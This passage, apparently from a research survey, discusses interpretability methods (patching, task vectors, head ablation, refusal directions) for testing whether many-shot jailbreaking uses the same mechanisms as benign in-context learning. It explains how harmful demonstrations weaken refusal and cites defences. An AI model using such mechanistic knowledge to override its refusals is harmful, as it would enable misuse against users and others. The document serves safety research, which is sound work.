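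Real models contain backup heads that become active when an experimenter disrupts others. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. A head can therefore look fairly unimportant in a necessity test even if it contributes most of the effect in normal use. Showing that harmful and benign learning share a mechanism requires testing both sufficiency and necessity for each kind of learning, because one head might be sufficient for both kinds and necessary for neither. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a blunter test of necessity, removing function-vector heads entirely.

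### A shared output stage

Harmful and benign in-context learning can use different attention heads to read the demonstrations but the same heads to produce the answer. For example, a late head that promotes agreeable opening phrases might contribute both to harmful compliance and to a benign task whose answer is "yes". Patching that head would affect both behaviors, even though the model used different heads to learn them from the demonstrations.

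Li and colleagues faced this ambiguity in experiments on harmless prompts. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the balance between the symbols shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They selected eight heads that carried this effect and removed them while the model did a different task. In that task, the model read 16 short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed, and judged which state had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the report task. Li and colleagues say the result can't separate "shared evidence processing from shared answer readout", because both tasks ended in "yes" or "no".

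Li and colleagues selected heads on symbol prompts that ended in a choice between "various" and "successful", then tested those heads with other word pairs. On their measure of how closely patching reproduces the effect, the heads scored 0.81 with "yes" and "no" but 0.43 with "cat" and "dog". Heads selected specifically for "cat" and "dog" scored 0.70, so part of what the original heads did evidently depended on the answer words.

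The experimenter could compare harmful learning with a task whose answers share no opening words with compliant replies, such as one that teaches the model to answer in Finnish. The experimenter could also patch the same heads on ordinary requests that the model answers with the opening words of compliant replies, without any demonstrations. If patching a head changes these answers as much as it changes the learned behaviour, the head probably belongs to the output stage.

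Patching at earlier positions, such as the end of each demonstrated answer, tests the model while it is still processing the examples. This requires donor and recipient prompts that line up token by token, which is difficult with open-ended dialogues. The yes/no personality questions with reversed answers make this possible, but they may not trigger refusal.

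## Comparing task vectors

Patching can show that harmful and benign demonstrations act at the same layer and position, but the activations there may still encode different information. To test this, an experimenter can extract a task vector from each kind of demonstration and compare the two vectors and their effects. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for many-shot jailbreaking, so the methods come from work on harmless tasks and on single harmful requests.

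### Extracting a task vector from the residual stream

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". The model predicts its answer at the last arrow, so by the middle layers the residual stream there should contain a summary of the task. It will also contain information about corn. Their procedure keeps the particular question out of the vector:

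1. Put the demonstrations before a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and run the model.
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector.
4. Let the remaining layers produce the answer.

The prompt in step 3 has no demonstrations, so any improvement must come from the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the vector, accuracy was 10–20%.

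A function vector, by contrast, sums the average outputs of a few selected heads, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream without erasing what is there. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) suggest that this difference may explain why task vectors tend to work better in late layers, where replacement can overwrite earlier results. Both kinds of vector have drawbacks for comparing harmful and benign learning. A task vector includes everything at its position, including the dialogue format and traces of the dummy query. A function vector contains less irrelevant material, but it will miss what other heads contribute to harmful learning if the experimenter selected its heads on benign tasks.

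In a chat model, the last token before the assistant's reply can take the place of the arrow. The experimenter should use the same dummy request after the harmful and benign demonstrations, and should repeat the comparison with both harmless and harmful requests. With a harmful dummy request, the state at that token also reflects whether the model is about to refuse. If the harmful and benign vectors are similar with a harmless request but not with a harmful one, the difference probably comes from refusal rather than learning.

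Before comparing two vectors, the experimenter has to show that each one works. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model performs nearly as well with it as with the full demonstrations, and better than with no demonstrations. Many tasks fail this test. Yanaka and Yamamoto gave two models ten demonstrations of finding the negating word in a sentence, or of finding the words that it negates. On questions the models had answered correctly with demonstrations, vectors for the easier task reached 80–90% accuracy at the best layers, while those for the harder one reached 0–50%. If a vector fails to transfer from harmful to benign prompts, the reason could simply be that it never captured what the model learned.

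If the standard methods fail, training can sometimes produce a better vector. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing vectors did not work for numerical functions that a small model had learned from examples. They built vectors from a weighted sum of all the heads in each layer and trained the weights to improve the model's answers. Training the weights would be risky for harmful demonstrations, because it might produce a vector that suppresses refusal without capturing anything the model learned from the examples.

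### What a raw cosine measures

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching components, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on length, so doubling one vector does not change it.

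Suppose the vector from harmful demonstrations is (3, 1, 0) and the vector from Finnish-answer demonstrations is (3, 0, 1). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 9/10 = 0.9. But the vectors share only their first component, which might encode only the question-and-answer format. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

Real activations have large common parts of this kind. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, cite earlier findings that a few dimensions can dominate similarity measures while contributing little to a model's behaviour. They therefore centre the vectors before computing any of their measures, by subtracting an average vector from each one.

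The cosines depend heavily on which average is subtracted. The average of the two example vectors is (3, 0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which have a cosine of −1. The effect is weaker in larger groups. If K vectors are centred on their own average and have equal lengths afterwards, their pairwise cosines average −1/(K−1), which is −0.25 for five tasks.

Subtracting the vector of a single control task causes the opposite error, making unrelated tasks look similar. If the harmful, benign and control vectors are all unrelated and equally long, the two differences have a cosine of 0.5 because both include the negated control vector. Averaging over K unrelated control tasks reduces this false similarity to 1/(K+1), or about 0.05 for 20 tasks. The best average therefore comes from at least 20 benign tasks in the same dialogue format, excluding the two tasks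 being compared.

Centring can't remove a difference in subject matter between the harmful demonstrations and the control tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. If so, the vector from demonstrations about fraud will contain information about both fraud and compliance, and only closely matched sets of demonstrations can separate the two.

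### Subtracting each head's expected output

The mean-field method of Adler and colleagues removes a different kind of common material. At each position, a head produces a weighted sum

z = Σ pᵢ vᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of its attention on token i and vᵢ is the vector that it reads there. Much of this output is routine. To estimate the routine part, the method averages a head's output over every place in a large body of text where the current token is, say, "October". A version for individual prompts estimates what the head would be expected to do given the particular text in front of it. The difference between the actual and the expected output is the head's mean-field deviation.

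There is good evidence that the deviation tracks in-context learning. Early in the training of three Pythia models, until around the time induction emerged, Adler and colleagues could replace every head with its average behaviour without making the model worse at predicting text. They also found that the deviations for a task work as function vectors. Selecting heads by the size of their deviation gave about as much transfer as selecting them by patching, and required only one forward pass.

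An experimenter could compare the same heads' deviations, rather than their raw outputs, on harmful and benign demonstrations. This should remove much of what the heads do with ordinary words, but probably not the effect of the format. A prompt made of a hundred similar exchanges is unusual, so its repetitive layout could produce large deviations whatever the exchanges are about. The experimenter would still need to subtract the average deviation across other tasks in the same format.

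### A ceiling and a floor

Even a centred cosine of 0.6 means little by itself. For a ceiling, the experimenter can split the harmful demonstrations into two random halves, extract a vector from each half, and measure how well they agree. The benign demonstrations need the same treatment. If the cosine is r_H for the harmful halves and r_B for the benign ones, and the disagreement is random noise, then a harmful and a benign vector that encode exactly the same thing should have a cosine of about

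ceiling = √(r_H · r_B)

With r_H = 0.64 and r_B = 0.81, the ceiling is 0.72, so a measured cosine of 0.7 would be almost as high as possible. All the vectors should come from the same number of demonstrations, since more demonstrations give less noisy vectors.

Pairs of unrelated benign tasks provide the floor. Random vectors are a poor substitute. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and almost any two states from the same model will be more alike than that. What matters is how far the harmful–benign cosine lies between the floor and the ceiling:

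position = (harmful–benign cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The invented figures below show how much this can differ from the raw cosine.

| Layer | Ceiling | Floor | Harmful–benign cosine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The cosine similarity is highest at layer 8, but even unrelated tasks have similar vectors there. The best evidence of a shared representation is at layer 14. An experimenter who reports only one layer could reach almost any conclusion, so experimenters should choose the layer in advance or report results for all layers.

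Hendel and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmless tasks. They extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks, and tasks of the same category, such as two kinds of translation, were also close. The floor for similarity should therefore come from tasks of different kinds. The two habits suggested for patching, answering in Finnish and ending each reply with a sentence count, give a useful intermediate point. If their vectors are as similar to each other as the harmful compliance vector is to the Finnish one, the harmful vector looks like another case of overriding a habit.

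The harmful vector may also contain a drop in refusal that the Finnish vector lacks. To remove it, the experimenter subtracts the part that lies along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If harmful and benign learning are shared but refusal is separate, the similarity should rise after this step. The unrelated benign vectors need the same subtraction so that the floor remains comparable.

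### Why low similarity does not prove separate function

Two vectors at right angles can have the same effect on a later layer. For example, if the layer responds only to the sum of a vector's two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) affect it equally, even though their cosine similarity is 0. The same heads can also write different content for different tasks, as in the earlier example of the colour and French prompts. Low similarity is therefore evidence against a shared representation at that site, but only weak evidence about whether the two kinds of learning share model components or a computation.

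A vector may also leave out part of what the demonstrations do. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, show that a head's output with demonstrations in the prompt always has the form

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is the output the head would have if it could not attend to the demonstrations, w is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and b is the demonstrations' contribution to its output. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the demonstrations, w is 0.2, so the contribution from the actual request shrinks to a fifth. A fixed vector can replace b, but it can't reproduce this shrinking, because the amount removed depends on the request.

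In many-shot jailbreaking, hundreds of demonstrations compete with one short request for attention. Part of the attack's effect may come from weakening the heads that detect that the request is harmful. Harmful and benign demonstrations could weaken those heads equally while contributing very different vectors, so comparing task vectors would miss this shared effect.

Xiong and colleagues found that w and b vary little between queries for a given task, so researchers can average them and apply the averages to new queries. On four models and eight tasks, this method generally worked better than fixed vectors, which did poorly on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. An experimenter could compare w and b in each attention head between harmful and benign prompts. The tests used eight demonstrations, so it is unknown whether the averages stay stable with hundreds of harmful dialogues.

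### Harmfulness and refusal directions

Two directions can have a low cosine and partly similar effects, as research on single harmful requests shows. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of three chat models at two token positions. At the end of the user's request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers subtracted one group's average state from the other's at each position, which gave a harmfulness direction at the first and a refusal direction at the second.

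On Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the state of a refused request and −0.14 for the state of an accepted one. These values are useful but not directly comparable, because they compare a single request's state with a direction, while the 0.1 compares two directions. The cosine between two refusal directions computed from separate halves of the data would be a better upper reference point.

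Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The reported cosine of 0.1 is not from Llama 3, where the two directions had nearly equal effects.

Zhao and colleagues then designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", as if the request now seemed harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The other models gave similar results.

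The test shows convincingly that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusal phrases. It is less conclusive about the refusal direction, which might also make a request seem more harmful but push the answer towards "No" strongly enough to hide this effect. The results for harmful requests are some evidence against this, since reversing the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" and reversing the refusal direction did not.

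The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B and found that their cosine peaks around layer 12, then falls until they are nearly at right angles at layer 27. The paper also extracted both directions from the first 32 tokens of the response. At layer 27, each one pointed roughly the same way as the matching direction from the prompt, and harmfulness and refusal remained nearly at right angles. The low cosine therefore isn't merely a result of measuring the two concepts at different token positions.

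A model may wrongly refuse a safe request, such as translating a harmless sentence that contains alarming words. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, found that the direction for such refusals in Llama-3.1-8B varies between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, whereas the direction for refusing harmful requests appeared to be much the same across tasks. At layer 17, the average direction for refusing safe requests had a cosine of only 0.41 with the harmful-request direction. If the benign comparator teaches the model to decline recipe requests, subtracting the harmful-request direction may therefore leave much of the refusal in the benign vector.

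Layer 12 is also where Maskey and colleagues found the clearest separation between tasks in the same model. Testing only that layer would give a strong signal about the task, but harmfulness and refusal are hardest to tell apart there.

All these directions come from comparing different requests, with no harmful demonstrations before them. Many-shot jailbreaking keeps the request fixed and changes what precedes it. The relevant quantity is

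Δ = (state after harmful demonstrations) − (state after control demonstrations)

with the same final request in both prompts. The experimenter could measure how much of Δ lies along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request, and how much lies along the refusal direction just before the reply. If refusal falls while harmfulness stays high, the demonstrations have changed what the model does about a harmful request without changing how it classifies the request. Zhao and colleagues saw this in some cases with adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates, whereas persuasive rewording could make the request itself register as harmless. They did not test many-shot prompts.

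### Inserting the vectors

Since a cosine can mislead in both directions, the experimenter should insert the vectors into the model and compare their effects. The recipient prompts contain neutral demonstrations followed by either a harmful request or an ordinary question. Four kinds of vector go into each: one from harmful demonstrations, one from the benign comparator, several from unrelated tasks and several random ones. All of them should be centred and scaled to the same length s:

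h′ = h + s · v / |v|

Without this scaling, a longer vector might look more effective only because it disturbs the model more. A single value of s could still favour one vector, so it is better to try several values, starting from the typical length of the natural vectors, and compare the resulting curves.

In high dimensions, a random vector barely overlaps with any direction the model uses, so it tests little beyond whether adding a vector of that size damages the model. As with patching, vectors from unrelated tasks are the stricter control.

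Each response needs separate scores for compliance, comparator-task performance and coherence. If the Finnish vector makes the model refuse a fraud request in Finnish, the vector has transferred the task but not compliance. If the model instead gives useful help with the fraud in Finnish, and unrelated vectors don't make it comply, the Finnish vector must also contain something that weakens refusal. The model will comply with ordinary questions whatever the vector, so only the comparator-task score is informative there.

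Another test shows whether a measured similarity matters for behaviour. The experimenter removes the part of the harmful vector that lies along the benign vector, rescales what remains and inserts it. If compliance is as high as with the full harmful vector, the similarity contributed little to the attack.

Hendel and colleagues' experiments suggest a further test, in which the demonstrations and the inserted vector conflict. They gave LLaMA 7B demonstrations of one task but replaced the state at the arrow with a vector from another. When the demonstrations turned present-tense verbs into past-tense ones and the vector was for turning "go" into "going", the model performed the vector's task 95% of the time. It did so 77% and 78% of the time for two other pairs of tasks, even though it could still attend to the demonstrations.

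An experimenter could take a prompt with harmful demonstrations and replace the state before the reply with the state from a prompt that has Finnish demonstrations and the same harmful request. If the model then refused in Finnish, the state at that position probably carries both the harmful pattern and the Finnish one. If it complied in Finnish, the harmful pattern reached the answer another way, perhaps through later heads that read the demonstrations directly. Replacing the state with one from an unrelated task would show how much compliance falls from overwriting alone.

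### Drift that resembles fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues observed that harmful demonstrations move the state for a harmful request towards the region for benign requests. They argue that this drift is equivalent to the effect of fine-tuning the model on the same examples. If they are right, and benign demonstrations also act like fine-tuning on benign examples, then harmful and benign learning would share a computation even where their task vectors differ.

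To measure the drift, Chen and colleagues ran harmful and benign requests without demonstrations and used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted the last token's state on the two leading axes. In both models they tested, the states for 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations fell in order between those for 1 and 16.

They do not report this measurement for benign demonstrations, so it is unclear whether the drift is specific to harmful ones. In all their harmful demonstrations, the request began with "How can I" and the answer was a bulleted list of instructions. Sixteen harmless exchanges in that form might also move the state towards the benign region, because they make the model likely to write another bulleted list. Dai and Patel found that ordinary helpful dialogues lowered harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B. If such dialogues moved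 the state towards the benign region while lowering compliance, the drift could not be the cause of compliance.

The drift was measured at the end of the prompt, so it could also be a sign of weakening refusal, whatever process caused it. Zhao and colleagues found that states there mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. They point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at that position simply because the model accepts both.

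The argument for equivalence is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues begin with the activations of a model after one small step of gradient descent, the usual method of fine-tuning, on N harmful examples. A first-order approximation gives the change in the state Z for request x:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

where η is the step size, Lᵢ is the model's error on example i and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. This describes how fine-tuning would change the state. That demonstrations change it in the same way is a further claim, which rests on earlier theoretical work linking context to small changes in effective weights. And because the sum is divided by N, the formula describes an average update, which need not grow as demonstrations are added. Nothing in it depends on the examples being harmful, so it can't show whether harmful and benign learning differ.

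Results from their own defence fit poorly with a simple sum of updates, which would be the same in any order. With 32 harmful demonstrations, 63.5% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on one benchmark. Adding a single refusal example reduced this to 58.0% when it was placed at the start of the prompt, 42.5% in the middle, and 4.2% after the request. A token in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so a refusal example placed after the request can't change the state at the request itself and must act at later positions.

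Chen and colleagues do not compare the drift with that of a fine-tuned model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful compliance. The models began to accept harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the request hardly changed, and they report similar results for the refusal representation. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore change the internal state less than many-shot prompts do, although the studies used different models and measures.

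A direct test would fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful demonstrations and another on matched benign ones, then put each set separately in the original model's prompt. All four conditions would end with the same request, and the experimenter would measure how each one changes the model's internal state compared with the original model given only the request. If the theory is right, the change from harmful demonstrations should resemble the change from harmful fine-tuning more than the change from benign fine-tuning, and benign demonstrations should show the reverse.

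## Removing attention heads and scoring both kinds of task

Two similar task vectors could come from different attention heads. An experimenter can test whether harmful and benign in-context learning depend on the same heads by removing the heads that matter most for one kind and measuring the effect on the other. Nobody appears to have published this test, and the best-controlled ablation study, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), used only harmless tasks.

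### What to remove and what to score

The experimenter first divides the tasks into two groups, one used only to choose heads and the other only to measure the damage from removing them. The first group contains several categories of harmful request and several benign comparator tasks, and the second contains different categories and tasks. Otherwise, a head could rank highly because of some quirk of the selection tasks, and testing on the same tasks would hide the mistake.

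The experimenter then ranks the heads separately for harmful and benign demonstrations, as in the patching design. After removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on from either list, they take the same four measurements:

- compliance with harmful requests after harmful demonstrations
- performance on the comparator tasks after benign demonstrations
- both of these scores with no demonstrations in the prompt
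- how well the model predicts ordinary text, as a check on its general language ability

The scores without demonstrations distinguish damage to in-context learning from other changes. Suppose removing some heads lowers compliance after harmful demonstrations from 50% to 20%. If the model also becomes much more inclined to refuse without demonstrations, the heads may have had nothing to do with in-context learning. A safety-trained model may already refuse almost every harmful request without demonstrations, so detecting this change requires a continuous score, such as the logit difference between complying and refusing.

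Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, use the same idea in their main score. They define the "ICL benefit" as a model's accuracy with ten demonstrations minus its accuracy with none, and measure how much of that benefit disappears after ablation. Compliance can be scored with the same subtraction.

Existing ablation studies on harmful prompts do not measure benign in-context learning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that removing selected heads made a model less likely to comply with jailbreak prompts while mostly preserving its behaviour on benign instructions. Because of the ceiling problem, this result can't show whether the model could still learn from benign examples. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* separated heads that support continuing a text from heads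 that support refusing, but scored its ablations only on harmful requests.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing an attention head means replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt.

Zero ablation is the simplest, but it can put the model in an unnatural state. If a head's output is usually far from zero, later layers will have adapted to receiving it. There is also a side effect from normalisation. Before the model reads the residual stream, it divides the vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for a head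 in the last layer:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δd

Here S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and Δd is the change in the head's own contribution to the right answer's logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the head looks only about 60% as important as it was.

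The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M contributed most. Normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been increasing that logit.

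Mean ablation keeps the vector closer to its usual size, but the result depends on which prompts are averaged. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over their whole collection of tasks, while Crosbie and Shutova used 500 long passages of unrelated text. An average over harmful demonstrations would put much of the demonstrated pattern back into the model, since Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from just such averages. An important head would then appear not to matter. Averaging over neutral demonstrations in the same dialogue format avoids this.

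Resample ablation patches in the head's output from a randomly chosen donor prompt. The head really produces this output, but it carries the content of one particular prompt, so the experimenter has to repeat the ablation with many donors. The donors should also be neutral demonstrations in the same format.

The choice of ablation method can reverse a result. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) tested three Pythia models on two families of rules for labelling pairs of numbers. Zero-ablating the heads that supported the right answer lowered accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family. Mean-ablating the same heads lowered accuracy for one family and raised it for the other. Yin and Steinhardt's main findings, by contrast, held under mean ablation, zero ablation and substitution of a different head's output. A claim about harmful and benign learning should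 hold under at least two methods.

Weakening heads is not a reliable substitute for removing them. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, scaling the outputs of important heads up or down changed compliance only weakly and inconsistently, and did not predict the effect of removing them.

### The controls in Yin and Steinhardt's study

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find out whether induction heads or function-vector heads contribute more to in-context learning. They used 26 tasks to choose the function-vector heads and 19 others to measure how much removing heads hurt performance, with ten demonstrations in each prompt. They chose induction heads without using any tasks, by measuring how strongly each head attended to the right earlier token in repeated strings of random tokens.

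They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads and compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random heads. Any model gets worse as it loses heads, so only damage beyond this baseline is evidence about a particular type of head. Induction heads tend to be in slightly earlier layers than function-vector heads, so they also removed random heads from specific layers, in case some layers were more sensitive to losing heads.

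At first, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads but less than removing function-vector heads. Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the models none did, but a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads, and vice versa. Removing many heads with high induction scores therefore also removes heads that carry task information.

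To separate the two contributions, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, but kept any head in the top 2% for function vectors when removing induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction when removing function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still did considerable damage. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that scored highly on both measures.

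The experimenter should remove three groups of heads separately: those that rank highly only for harmful demonstrations, those that rank highly only for benign ones, and those that rank highly for both. Sparing every head in the third group would spare exactly the heads that a shared mechanism would use. If the mechanism is fully shared, removing that group should cause most of the damage to both kinds of learning.

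Which type of head mattered more also depended on how learning was measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for accuracy on demonstrated tasks. The gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew.

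Research on many-shot jailbreaking also uses two scores, the log-probability of prewritten answers and the compliance rate. Induction heads might matter for one and function-vector heads for the other. The experimenter should therefore report both scores and never compare an ablation scored by log-probability on harmful prompts with one scored by accuracy on benign prompts.

### Whether induction heads are essential

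Crosbie and Shutova had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. One of their tasks was to label four-letter strings "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in ABAB, and "Bar" otherwise. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right, where guessing would give 50%. Removing 1% of its heads, about ten, lowered its accuracy to 59.7% if they were induction heads and to 85.9% if they were random heads.

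Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of its heads reduced the benefit of ten demonstrations by 63.8% if those were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On most tasks, removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more with demonstrations than without, so it mainly damaged the model's ability to learn from demonstrations.

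The disagreement most likely arises because Crosbie and Shutova did not spare the heads that also carry function vectors. The tasks may matter too, since spotting a repeated pair of letters is close to what an induction head does by definition. Model size and the choice of metric do not explain the disagreement, because both models have more than 1 billion parameters, and Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy on demonstrated tasks, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

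Another experiment by Crosbie and Shutova seems to favour induction, but it may have disabled the function-vector mechanism too. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to the tokens that had followed similar ones earlier in the prompt. On the letter task, blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, almost as far as removing the heads did. However, for letter tasks the block covered all the labels in the demonstrations, along with line breaks and colons, and a function-vector head presumably must attend to the labels as well.

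The number of heads removed may also matter. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) used the same kinds of letter-pattern tasks and found that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved performance.

More recent evidence from *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) supports the distinction between the two metrics but suggests that a head's importance also depends on how the model's depth is produced. The paper applies the exclusion method to three models in the 3-billion-parameter class. One was a standard transformer, one started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of them during training, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy on demonstrated tasks more than removing induction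 heads did, while removing induction heads hurt the token-loss difference more. But removing larger shares of the induction heads lowered both scores further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

They also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The effect of removing function-vector heads levelled off early, but the effect of removing induction heads kept growing and, in the grown and looped models, eventually became larger. This test measured the prediction of ordinary text, but it suggests that results from ten demonstrations may not hold for several hundred. Induction heads that hardly matter in a short prompt could matter a good deal in a many-shot attack.

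### Heads that copy false labels

An older study, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), addressed harm more directly. It gave models up to 40 demonstrations of a classification task with either correct or consistently wrong labels, such as "positive" for every negative review. The models gave the wrong label more often as the number of wrong demonstrations grew.

When Halawi and colleagues read out the predictions of intermediate layers, prompts with correct and wrong demonstrations gave similar accuracy in early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, they diverged around layer 14. Zeroing all attention heads after layer 16 raised average accuracy after wrong demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.6%, while accuracy after correct demonstrations fell only from 65.5% to 64.5%. Zeroing the MLP layers instead had almost no effect. The gain from removing late heads was smaller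 in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX removing them did not improve accuracy.

Halawi and colleagues then used a toy dataset to pick five heads in GPT-J that attended strongly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class, and tested the effect of removing them on 14 real datasets. Removing these heads narrowed the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong demonstrations by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy after correct ones. Removing five random heads had almost no benefit. They took their results to suggest that models often process benign and harmful behaviour differently.

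The ceiling problem makes the ablation weak support for that conclusion. A model that can classify a review as negative without the demonstrations can still answer correctly after its label-copying heads are removed. The same heads could therefore copy both true and false labels, but removing them would affect accuracy only when the labels were false. The score used to select the five heads measures attention to labels from the same class, whether or not those labels are true. A fairer comparison would use correct demonstrations with arbitrary labels, such as "A" for positive and "B" for negative, which the model can't infer without the demonstrations.

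False labels are also only a partial stand-in for harmful compliance. In both cases the demonstrations push against what the model would otherwise do. But classifying a film review is not a request that calls for refusal, and most of the models that Halawi and colleagues studied had no chat training. Harmful answers also differ from false labels in that they may be accurate and can run to several paragraphs rather than a word or two. The experiment may help explain how demonstrations override a default, but it does not show how they override refusal.

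*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) provides a benign example of an override without the ceiling problem, using off-by-one addition, in which every demonstrated sum is one too high. After 16 demonstrations, a model gave answers that were one too high 86% of the time. With six heads removed, it gave the ordinary sum every time, so the heads were evidently needed for the override but not for addition. None of the six was among the model's function-vector heads, so an experimenter who tests only function-vector heads could miss the ones that override a model's usual answer.

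### Single and double dissociations

Suppose removing some heads reduces harmful learning but leaves benign learning intact. This result, called a single dissociation, doesn't show that the heads serve only harmful learning. Both kinds of learning could use the same heads, with harmful learning more easily disrupted by their removal. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain-damaged patients. A patient who can still add but can no longer multiply may have lost some of a general capacity, such as working memory, that multiplication needs more of.

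Single dissociations also occur between benign tasks that are almost identical. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on two sequence rules, ABA and ABB. Adding a function vector to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to 86% on ABA and 89% on ABB. With the vector still added, removing seven heads involved in symbolic induction lowered accuracy to 65% on ABA but left it at 89% on ABB. Since ablation can separate two rules this similar, a selective effect on harmful learning may have nothing to do with harm. Experimenters should measure how often ablation separates two benign tasks before drawing conclusions from a separation between a harmful task and a benign one.

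A double dissociation is stronger evidence, because greater fragility can't explain both halves of it. Neuropsychologists have nevertheless raised several objections to this kind of inference, and they apply to models as well:

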